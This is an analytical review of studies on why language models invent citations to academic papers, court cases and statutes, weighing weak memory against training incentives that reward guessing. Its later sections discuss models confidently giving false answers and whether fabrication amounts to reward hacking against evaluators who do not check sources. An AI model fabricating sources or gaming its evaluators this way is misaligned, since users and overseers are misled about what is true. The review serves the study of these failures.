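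DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout appear in both audits, and all three did much better in Naser's. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a real paper in 71% of its citations there, compared with 45% of its responses to Topaz and colleagues. The figures are 67% and 37% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 51% and 2% for Llama 4 Scout. Part of the difference arises because Topaz and colleagues required a working identifier, so their figures leave out real papers with dead or mismatched identifiers. The tasks also differ in a way that matters for the memory view, because Naser's lets a model choose any eight papers on a topic, so it can list the ones it remembers best. The task set by Topaz and colleagues requires a paper on the exact point made in a particular passage. Most of these passages had previously carried an invented reference, so a suitable real paper may be obscure or may not exist.

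The matching rule matters as well. Naser gave each citation a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and any citation scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated. A citation with the exact title of a real paper, half of the authors correct and the wrong year scores 60 + 10 + 0 = 70, so it counts as hallucinated. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the pooled rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, with individual models ranging from 9.3% to 23.8%. These lower figures are probably closer to the rate of fabrication in the sense used here. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 citations that scored from 65 to 79, it classified 71 of them as real.

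Naser reports a hallucination rate of 55.0% when the prompt asked for influential papers and 74.1% when it asked for recent advances. The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both, so it must include other citations. These may come from a third kind of prompt, which supplied a list of papers and told the model to choose from it. Citations picked from a list would nearly all be real and would lower the average. Naser doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the published rates are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often models fabricate citations from memory.

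Those comparisons mostly fit the memory view. Every model did worse on recent papers than on influential ones. By field, the rate was lowest for language processing and AI (26.6%), where many papers are free online, and highest for structural engineering (50.1%), where papers appear mainly in subscription journals. The larger model did better in both pairs that Naser compared. Anthropic's small models went against the trend over time, with the rate rising from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. It also rose at the looser threshold. Naser suggests that the newer model may have been trained on less academic text or that post-training may have changed how it handles requests for citations, but has no data to decide between these explanations.

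Naser also concludes that fabrication is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", because 3,030 answers in a control condition contained no citations. But the control prompt told the models not to cite papers, so the result shows that they followed this instruction, not what they would have done without it.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Their paper, *GhostCite*, reports an even wider range of fabrication rates, from 14.23% to 94.93%. They compared only titles, so a real paper cited with the wrong year or coauthor did not count as fabricated. The similarity scores of the models' titles rose gradually from low to high, whereas those of references in real papers were close to 1. Many of the models' titles were therefore neither copies nor complete inventions, as one would expect if models often recall titles only in part.

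| Audit | What the model had to do | What counts as fabricated | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Write a short paper with a bibliography | No work with a similar title and authors | 18% to 55% of citations |
| Topaz and colleagues | Supply the reference missing from a passage | No paper with that title | 10.2% to 98.4% of responses |
| Naser, strict threshold | List papers on a topic | Weak combined match on title, authors and year | 11.4% to 56.8% of citations |
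| Naser, loose threshold | List papers on a topic | Very weak combined match | 9.3% to 23.8% of citations |
| *GhostCite* | Give references in a research area | No paper with a sufficiently similar title | 14.2% to 94.9% of citations |

### Citation counts and recall

People other than a model's developers usually cannot count how often a reference appears in its training data, so Niimi used a paper's citation count as a stand-in. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to name five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained at least one error, and 17 matched no paper.

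Niimi first split the 100 references at the median citation count, 818, and found that the more cited half scored much higher for accuracy. That comparison is partly circular, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citations. The 17 fabricated references presumably all fell into the less cited half and lowered its score.

A second analysis avoids this by leaving out the fabrications. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, an extended version of the study, measures how similar each remaining reference was to the true one on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75, and the fitted line was:

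similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

The line rises by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in citations, from about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations to 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. This is good evidence that prominence improves recall of a paper's details, at least for one model and one field. It is only indirect evidence about fabrication, because the analysis includes no fabricated papers.

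Niimi also estimates two thresholds. Recall starts to replace invention at around 90 citations and becomes nearly word-for-word from 1,248, the citation count of the least cited paper that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. However, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, journal, volume and pages for a paper on retrieval with 12,218 citations. Only 15 references were fully correct, although about half had more than 818 citations. So 1,248 is better read as the point from which perfect recall becomes possible.

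Among the partly wrong references, titles and first authors improved steadily with citation count, while coauthors and journal names stayed mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. The coauthor errors agree well with the invented coauthors in the biomedical test.

The publication year, however, had almost no relation to citation count (a correlation of 0.038). Niimi infers that models don't store the year with the reference and instead guess when research on the topic was most active. A simpler possibility is that the year came from the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 filled in as the year. All four errors that Niimi prints in detail have 2023 as the false year. In the biomedical test, by contrast, the year was right in 95.8% of references that had a working identifier and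 65.0% of those that named a real paper but had no working identifier.

A paper's fame can cause citation errors as well as prevent them. When asked about generative adversarial networks, a method of training two neural networks against each other, GPT-4.1 credited Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Goodfellow is the first author of two well-known papers with almost identical titles, and other people have written surveys of the field. The model seems to have blended these works. Smith and colleagues' account of facts that overlap and interfere in storage, described earlier, would predict such mistakes between similar papers.

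In a stronger design, the researcher chooses both famous and obscure papers and asks the model for each by name. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch did this with 931 papers. Accuracy across the fields of a reference was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. However, the models could search the web, and Rao and Callison-Burch attribute part of the decline to search. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training knowledge ended before 2025. Poor memory can't explain that drop, since GPT-5 should not have remembered either group. The newest papers were probably harder to find online.

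### The preference for famous papers

If models memorise famous papers best, they should also suggest them too often. The real papers in Naser's audit had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130, depending on the model, while papers in those fields typically have 50 to 100 citations. But one of the two prompts was for "the most important and influential papers", so a good answer would include highly cited work anyway. The medians also exclude real papers that a model had memorised too poorly to pass the matching rule, and those are likely to be less famous.

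Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, made a fairer comparison. They asked six models to rewrite citation sentences from 1,746 language-processing papers, then compared each model's choice of citation with the human authors' choice in the same place. The models cited popular and older papers more often than the human authors did. The gap was largest where the human authors cited a paper to contrast it with their own work, which is where people often cite recent, little-known papers. The evidence on age is mixed, though. According to a summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), experiments by Algaba and colleagues also found a strong preference for highly cited papers, but with a preference for recent ones.

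Memory probably explains only part of why models' citations concentrate on the same papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models real papers, hid signs of status such as citation counts, and limited how many papers a model could cite. Models from different companies still concentrated on the same papers, and the text of the papers was enough to predict which. Experts who saw the same selections showed no detectable preference of that kind. The models didn't need to recall any references, but they may have recognised well-known titles, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out memory.

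### The seen-once argument

Kalai and Vempala state the link between frequency and error as a theorem. They assume that the training documents are drawn independently, that each states at most one arbitrary fact, and that all the facts are true. Even then, they argue, a model that predicts text well will produce falsehoods at a certain minimum rate.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 documents, and 400,000 of them state a fact that appears in no other document. The remaining 600,000 repeat facts that occur at least twice. The argument then goes as follows:

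1. Take one document out at random. There is a 40% chance that its fact appears nowhere in the rest. A new document is in almost the same position, so about 40% of future documents will state a fact that the training set lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
2. A model is "calibrated", in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text. Since 40% of real text states unseen facts, a calibrated model has to devote about 40% of its output to statements that it has never seen.
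3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and there are far more plausible false ones. Almost all of that 40% will therefore be false.

With the error terms included, the bound is:

false output ≥ S/n − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

S is the number of facts that appear exactly once, F is the number of facts, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the example gives:

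0.4 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.393

So at least 39% of what the model states will be false. The bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, as long as the unseen statements are about equally likely to be true and occur about equally often. *Innovation* (2026) restates the theorem and examines weaker assumptions. Without the condition on how often unseen facts occur, the error term grows with the number of documents, and for a large enough training set the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

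In their abstract, Kalai and Vempala name references to articles and books as facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, and state that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about them. They argue that people publish in order to be noticed, so even a paper that nobody cites will appear on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. By their reasoning, the argument about facts that appear only once does not explain why models invent papers.

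Suppose that a training set contains 1,000,000 mentions of references and only 2% are of works that appear once. The bound falls to 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.0127, or about 1.3%. Even the best model in Naser's audit, judged by the loose threshold, got 9.3% of its citations wrong. If Kalai and Vempala are right about how often references appear, rarity in the training data can't by itself explain why models fabricate so many of them.

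This objection has limits, because the theorem gives only a minimum rate. A minimum of 1.3% is compatible with an actual rate of 50%, though something other than the seen-once argument has to account for the difference.

Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. A model may have more parameters than there are articles, but it needs those parameters for everything else it has learned. They also mention giving the model access to a database of facts, which could help even if the database contained nothing beyond the training data. On this account, the reference was in the training data but the model did not retain it. The differences between large and small models fit this explanation well, as do Niimi's results. The theorem treats a fact that appears twice as one that a model could have learned, whereas a paper seemed to need dozens of citations before GPT-4.1 recalled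 its details even moderately well.

They also make an exception for papers published within the last day or so, which other pages have not yet had time to mention. For a model whose training has ended, the exception also covers everything published since. This helps explain why models do worse when asked for recent work, but not why they also invent older, influential papers.

Another reply, which Kalai and Vempala don't make, is that a training set may contain a reference many times but connect it to a particular claim only once. Someone who asks for a study showing that a certain drug raises the risk of falls needs that connection as well as the reference. If such connections are much rarer than references, that could explain the large difference between listing papers on a topic and filling a gap in a passage. No experiment here measures the two separately, so this remains a guess.

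The theorem also assumes a model that writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala note that errors may be more common when a prompt differs from the training text, and some prompts have no true completion. If no real paper supports a passage, a model with better recall still can't find one, and the only correct response is to decline to cite one.

Models can decline to answer because the theorem applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. In the worked example, a model could avoid nearly all its errors by withholding the 40% of statements that were not in its training data. This would make it worse at predicting text but more truthful as an assistant. Yet 24 of the 26 models in the biomedical test declined fewer than 3% of requests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models each gave an answer when asked for the title of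 Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none had the title or the year right. Weak memory explains why they could not recall the title, but they could still have declined to answer, and the paper attributes their failure to do so partly to scoring rules that reward guessing.

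## Legal and other doctrinal citations from memory

Statutes are a better test of the memory view than academic papers, which no index lists in full. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has 99 articles, so a citation of Article 120 must be false. Experimenters can also write questions that have exactly one correct article, and compare a law that people often discuss online with one they seldom mention. Other doctrinal citations, which invoke an official text as authority for a rule, offer the same advantage if the text has fixed numbering, as many scriptures do. The measurements below all concern law.

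Fixed numbering also makes guessed citations harder to detect. The GDPR has 99 articles, so a model that answers a GDPR question with any number from 1 to 99 cites a real one. If that article covers a different subject, the citation is misgrounded rather than fabricated. Counting nonexistent provisions therefore misses many guesses, especially in long codes. Legislatures also amend and repeal provisions, so the checker needs a list of those in force on the relevant date.

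Case law has no complete list to check citations against, which is why so many of the cases in Naboulsi's study could not be verified. A researcher can avoid this problem by starting with decisions known to exist and asking the model about them.

### Questions about real cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale with models that are now several generations old. They sampled 5,000 decisions each from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts. They put 14 kinds of question to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

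The researchers had the correct answers on record for nine kinds of question, such as who wrote the opinion or whether the court affirmed the lower court's decision. For the other five, which included the facts of the case and its central holding, they asked each question twice and counted an error only if the two answers contradicted each other. This second method gives a minimum error rate, because it misses mistakes that a model repeats.

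On the questions with recorded answers, the overall error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Both figures combine wrong judges and wrong outcomes with wrong citations, so neither is a rate of fabricated citations. In the most relevant task, the model had to provide the citation for a named case. A wrong answer gives a false location for a real case, which is a metadata error, although Liu and colleagues' rule would count it as a hallucination. The table shows the share of wrong citations. Some prompts began with three example questions and answers.

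| Model and prompt | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 62.1% | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 68.4% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 64.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| PaLM 2, three examples | 83.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2, three examples | 95.3% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4's 27.0% error rate on district court citations looks too low. If every response not counted as an error were correct, GPT-4 would have given the right citation for 73% of district court cases but only 31% of Supreme Court cases. Dahl and colleagues do not count refusals as errors, so GPT-4 more likely declined to answer many of the district court questions.

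Refusals would also explain an odd result from the task that asked for a quotation from each decision. Without examples, GPT-4's error rate was 0.1% for both appeals courts and district courts. With three examples in the prompt, it rose to 63.7% and 74.3%, respectively. GPT-3.5's rate rose from roughly zero to 100%. Most likely the examples changed whether the models answered at all, because neither model can have known a quotation from almost every one of 10,000 mostly obscure decisions and then lost that knowledge when the prompt changed. Dahl and colleagues describe refusals as generally rare, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

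Across the tasks with recorded answers, the models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. That pattern fits the memory view, since people write more about the Supreme Court, but the questions account for part of it. One task asked which court had decided a case, and the prompt included the citation. Only Supreme Court decisions appear in *U.S. Reports*, so the citation revealed the answer for those cases. Three of the four models made no errors on them. A district court case could come from any of 94 courts, and GPT-4 was wrong on 83% of those cases.

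Comparisons within a single court avoid this problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by PageRank, which rates a case highly if many other cases cite it, especially heavily cited ones. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile. Errors were also less common for decisions from 1953 to 1969 than for the oldest and newest ones. Niimi found much the same relationship between fame and recall for computer science papers.

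A court's fame among lawyers, however, only roughly predicts how well models do on its cases. Of the regional appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits and worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential.

### Recovering a court's own citations

A lawyer who asks a model for help usually wants authorities for an argument and doesn't have the case names yet. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tests this situation with 23,646 items built from 1,000 recent US opinions. In the retrieval task, the model gets a short question based on the facts of an opinion and has to list the cases the opinion cites. In one example, a lawyer in New Jersey represents a passenger whose car the police searched without a warrant, and the opinion contains more than a dozen citations. In a completion task, the model gets two to four of the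 citations and has to supply the rest.

None of the 21 models reached an F1 score of 7 out of 100 on either task, measured against the court's list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.80 for retrieval and 6.35 for completion.

Matching a court's list is a very demanding standard, and these scores show that models rarely meet it. A judge chooses among many cases that would support the same point, so even a lawyer with a full law library would miss much of the list. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the models invented cases.

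Chen and colleagues also report a Misleading Answer Rate (MAR), calculated over the retrieval task, the completion task and a third task that asks the model to identify the case behind an anonymised set of facts:

MAR = failed answers that name a case or citation / all failed answers

An answer fails if it scores 40 or less out of 100. The MAR was 89.2% for GPT-5-mini and above 94% for each of the other 20 models.

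The MAR does not measure how often models fabricate cases, because an answer that names five real and relevant cases still counts as misleading if the court cited none of them. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of unmatched citations into four groups: nonexistent or unverifiable, wrongly cited, real but irrelevant, and real and possibly relevant. They do not report how many fell into each group, so the share of invented cases remains unknown. The MAR does show that when models failed, they seldom declined to answer. The prompt encouraged this by telling them to act as legal research experts and list the relevant citations directly.

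Meta's Llama models improved at every step in size on the retrieval task, from 0.28 with 1 billion parameters to 0.75 with 3 billion, 1.47 with 8 billion and 3.82 with 70 billion. These results fit the memory view better than Chen and colleagues suggest. They argue that the failure is "not simply a capacity problem" because larger models gained so little. SaulLM-54B, trained on legal text, scored 3.77, so specialised training gave it no visible advantage over a somewhat larger general model.

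Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at producing them, but their scoring makes this hard to assess. When a model has to find an error in a citation, it gets two points out of five for claiming an error without giving the right correction, even if the citation was correct. A model that always did this would score 40 out of 100, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. Scores were higher, from 67 to 96, when the model had to judge whether a named case was the right authority. But in the example they print, the question opens with the name of the correct case and then asks about a different one, so a model can spot the mismatch without remembering either case.

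### A famous law and an obscure one

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, compared the GDPR with Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which dates from 2021 and has 43 articles, one since repealed. Both laws cover consent, data breaches, transfers abroad and penalties. If models fabricate because of weak memory, they should do much worse on the Saudi law, which appears far less on the web.

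The benchmark has 60 questions on each law:

- 24 direct questions ask which article governs a subject, such as the transfer of data to another country.
- 18 verification questions ask whether a particular article governs a subject. In half of them, the article named is wrong.
- 18 trap questions ask for an article that does not exist.

Alrajeh wrote every question in both Arabic and English and put them to three free-to-use models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The prompt always allowed the model to answer that no such article exists or that it was unsure.

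Alrajeh uses "fabrication" broadly to cover citing a real but incorrect article, citing a number outside the law's range, and attributing content to the repealed article. Only a number outside the range is a fabricated citation in the narrower sense used so far. The models' errors stayed within the Saudi law's numbering, according to Alrajeh, so most or all were misgrounded citations, labeled wrong-article answers in the table.

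| Model | GDPR, direct questions correct | Saudi law, direct questions correct | GDPR, wrong-article answers, all questions | Saudi law, wrong-article answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 0% | 42% |

A model that picked one of the Saudi law's 42 remaining articles at random would be right about 2% of the time, so GPT-OSS-120B did only slightly better than chance.

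The language of the question made no clear difference. Nemotron and Gemini were somewhat more accurate in English and GPT-OSS in Arabic, with wide margins of error in each case. On the trap questions, the models cited an article in 30% of English answers and 31% of Arabic ones. The gap between the two laws therefore comes from what the models had learned about each one. If it came from weak Arabic, the models would have done poorly on Arabic questions about the GDPR and well on English questions about the Saudi law, and they did neither.

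Of the wrong citations on Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% were within three articles of the correct one, compared with about 15% expected if the models had picked wrong articles at random. The most common error was to miss by one. The models may have learned roughly where each subject comes in the law, or they may have relied on the conventional order of such laws, which tend to put definitions first and penalties near the end.

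The models also repeatedly cited the same few articles in error. They wrongly cited Article 13 (on the duty to inform people) 12 times and Article 7 (on making consent a condition) 10 times, sometimes in reply to trap questions.

Some trap questions asked for rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law does not, such as the right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR. In 15 answers to these questions, no model attributed the GDPR's article number to the Saudi law. If similar facts interfere with one another, as Smith and colleagues propose, we would expect at least a few such errors, but 15 answers are only weak evidence against their account.

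The hardest traps for the models involved deadlines. Saudi Arabia sets its 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach in separate regulations, so no article of the law itself contains it. When the models were asked which article sets deadlines of this kind, six of their nine answers named an article. They also described the contents of the repealed Article 32 in two of four answers. Alrajeh counts these two answers as unambiguous fabrications, but a model may have learned what the article said before its repeal, in which case its answer would be out of date rather than invented.

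Alrajeh collected 372 of the 720 planned responses because the free services limited daily use. Only 55 came from Gemini, so its 40% on direct Saudi questions probably rests on about ten answers. The questions ran in random order, so the missing responses should not favour either law. Many of the collected responses are to the same question in another language or from another model, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. One person verified all the reference answers. These weaknesses matter for the finer comparisons, but they are too small to explain a gap between 94% or more and 40% or less.

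### Invented laws and invented sections

Almost all the Saudi errors involved real article numbers, so they don't show how often models cite provisions that don't exist. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured this for Thai law with much newer models. It gave 33 models the facts of 500 decided cases and asked for the verdict, the reasoning and the statute sections that apply. In one setting, the models had no search and no legal text, so every citation came from memory.

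They checked the citations against a collection of 106,041 sections from 5,912 Thai laws, which includes old versions and repealed laws. A citation counts as hallucinated if the cited law is not in the collection or does not have the cited section. They left out citations they could not check against the collection, such as those to ministerial regulations. The resulting count consists almost entirely of fabricated citations.

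In the results as of 13 November 2026, the best models almost never invented a section. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, and all of them existed. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of its 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of its 3,692. At the other extreme, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0% of the sections it cited.

A cited section can exist and still be the wrong one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the sections that each model cited with those that the court relied on, using an F1 score from 0 to 1. Models answering from memory scored at most 0.60. Some of the cited sections that the court did not rely on may have been relevant, as with the cases in LegalCiteBench. But a guessed section number is also likely to exist in a long code. The Thai Civil and Commercial Code has more than 1,500 sections, so a model that names the code correctly can add nearly any number up to 1,500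 and cite a real section.

This helps explain why invented laws far outnumber invented sections. Of the 19,815 hallucinated citations from all 33 models, 16,209 (82%) named a law that is not in the statute book, and 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law. The totals depend heavily on a few weak models. Most of the invented laws came from Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and Nemotron 3 Nano, which answered every question three times, while most of the stronger models answered once. The split could be quite different for a typical model.

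The strongest models recalled the most Thai law and invented the least, as the memory view predicts. Among models that recalled very little, however, the rate of invention varied widely:

| Model | Agreement with the court's sections, from memory (F1) | Sections cited that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.02 | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.03 | 37.6% |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 0.04 | 24.4% |
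| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0.02 | 23.8% |

SEA-LION v4.8 30B is the most useful of these because it is Nemotron 3 Nano with further post-training for Southeast Asian languages. After that training, the share of invented sections fell by almost half, while agreement with the courts barely improved. Z.ai's legal version of its GLM 5.3 Flash model shows a smaller change of the same kind. It invented 11.1% of its sections, compared with 14.9% for the original, although its answers from memory scored slightly worse overall.

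Post-training can therefore reduce invented citations without teaching a model which sections apply. It may have made the models more cautious, and it may also have taught them the names of real laws, so that more of their guesses landed on sections that exist. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Guessing when "unsure" was an allowed answer

In Alrajeh's test, models could always decline to name an article, but they did so least often where their recall was weakest. They correctly declined in 89.3% of answers to trap questions about the GDPR, compared with 50.0% for trap questions about the Saudi law. Gemini never declined on the direct Saudi questions. It answered 40% of them correctly and named a wrong article for the other 60%.

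Memory can explain part of this difference, because a model has to know a whole law to tell that it has no article on some subject, and it may know the GDPR better than the Saudi law. But a model can answer that it is unsure without knowing the law. Alrajeh's prompt offered "no such article" and "unsure" as a single option, so the high figure for the GDPR could reflect knowledge of the law, caution, or both. The low figure for the Saudi law is easier to interpret, because a cautious model would have chosen that option more often for a law it barely knew.

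The models' confidence scores were also high when their answers were wrong. Alrajeh had the models give a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer, and 91% of the wrong-article answers had a score of at least 0.8. Wrong-article answers averaged 0.91, and correct answers averaged 0.95. No cut-off between those averages would remove most of the errors without also removing most of the correct answers.

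False premises produced a similar pattern. When a verification question named the wrong article, the models accepted the error in 19.2% of answers and rejected it in 63.5%. Dahl and colleagues tested older models by asking about dissenting opinions that particular Supreme Court justices had never written. GPT-4 accepted the premise 69.1% of the time. Llama 2 never did, but often because it denied that the case or the justice existed.

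A stronger instruction helps some models. Chen and colleagues repeated their retrieval and completion tasks with three small open models, adding an instruction not to guess and to say when they could not verify a citation. Almost none of the answers were correct with or without this instruction, so the models should have declined nearly every time.

| Model | Declined, original prompt | Declined, with the request not to guess |
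|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.2% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 1.7% |

A short added instruction made Llama and Qwen decline in about a third of cases, so they must have been able to decline in many more cases than they did without it. Their memory was the same under both prompts. The instruction hardly changed Mistral's responses, and neither poor recall nor a lack of permission to decline explains that.

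Dahl and colleagues' data suggest that some models have a means of telling a guessed citation from a remembered one. They estimated each model's confidence by drawing ten more answers at random and counting how many agreed with its main answer. They then measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. When asked for the citations of appeals court cases, without examples in the prompt, PaLM 2 was wrong almost every time, yet the gap was only 0.004. Its confidence must therefore also have been close to zero, meaning that the ten extra answers hardly ever matched the main one.

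The same method works less well for questions with few plausible answers. GPT-4 named the wrong author for about 80% of Supreme Court opinions, and the gap was 0.44, so it must often have repeated the same wrong justice. For volume and page numbers, though, PaLM 2's probabilities were spread over so many possibilities that a simple program could have detected the guessing. Poor memory explains why PaLM 2 did not have the right numbers, but it does not explain why the model wrote a citation anyway.

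## The view that training rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance

Poor memory alone does not explain why a model invents a citation instead of saying that it has none. According to the incentive view, training causes this because developers score and select models in ways that give a lucky guess more credit than an honest "I don't know".

As in the test on Thai law, models that know equally little about a subject can behave very differently. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 microbial species with made-up names. The prompt allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. No model could have learned anything about these species, yet the share of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The models with the best and worst results, gpt-5-nano and Llama 3.2 3B respectively, are both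 small.

Noticing that a name is unfamiliar requires memory, so the models may not have been equal in every respect. But even a weak model may be able to notice this. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can decline to answer, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

### The scoring argument

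Most benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that under this rule a model never does better by abstaining. Suppose a benchmark asks for a citation that the model has a 5% chance of recalling. The expected score is 0.05 for answering and 0 for declining. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always answers earns about 50 points more than one that always declines, but it also writes about 950 false citations.

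The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the model has probability p of being right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Declining still scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The table gives the expected score for answering at two levels of confidence.

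| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model with a 5% chance | Model with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.50 | −1.00 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the third penalty as 2. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct figure. The model with a 5% chance of being right does better to decline if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 points.

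Benchmarks affect models indirectly, because developers tend to keep the data and training methods that raise scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks listed in the 2025 paper mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how ranking models by accuracy can favor guessing. Its o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher by two percentage points. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

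The argument is weaker for citations than for most exam questions because it assumes that a guess has some chance of being right. Someone guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance. A model guessing the title, volume and starting page of a paper it never learned has almost no chance, so it would score zero whether it guessed or declined. Models may learn to guess on easier questions and carry the habit over to citations, but the scoring argument alone does not establish that.

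### Evaluators who do not check

Preference training could create a stronger incentive to guess. An evaluator who compares two answers without looking up the references cannot tell a false citation from a true one, so a guessed citation earns the same credit however likely it is to be wrong.

Occasional checks may not be enough to change this. Suppose that evaluators give 1 point for a citation that looks right, but check a share q of citations and deduct L points for each false one they find. A citation that is certain to be false earns, on average:

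(1 − q) − qL

If evaluators check one citation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 9 points before the model does better by declining.

Naboulsi asks whether fabrication is therefore a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a proxy while doing worse on the real goal. Here the goal is an answer backed by real sources, and the proxy is whether the answer looks sourced. Fabrication qualifies only if evaluators (or the reward model trained to imitate them) prefer answers with citations and give false citations the same credit as real ones, and if that credit is what made the model fabricate more. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the reward and see whether fabrication changes with it. A rise in fabrication after training would not be proof, because training changes many things at once. Reward hacking does not require the model to know that its citations are false,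 and Naboulsi does not claim that models intend to deceive.

To see what a careless evaluator would prefer, Naboulsi built a simple one that scored answers on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and the plausibility of their authors and of their venues. It preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The evaluator's preference therefore depended almost entirely on the number of citations rather than on how realistic they looked.

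This evaluator was trained on answers from another model family, half from base models and half from post-trained ones. It seems to have learned to identify post-trained answers rather than to imitate human judgments. The result shows that an evaluator that counts citations would favour post-trained models, but it does not show that the people and reward models used in real training count citations.

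### Two objections

The first objection is that instruction-following could produce the same behaviour. A model asked for two sources may supply two simply because post-training has taught it to do what users ask. Naboulsi concedes that the study cannot separate this explanation from reward hacking.

Models can also learn to guess by imitation, without any reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned two small models on example answers to factual questions. None of the examples was an abstention. The average rate of false answers across four benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 53.1% to 75.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and both models stopped abstaining altogether. Fine-tuning a model on answers full of references it does not remember may likewise teach it to fabricate references. Training would still cause the fabrications, but they would not be reward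 hacking.

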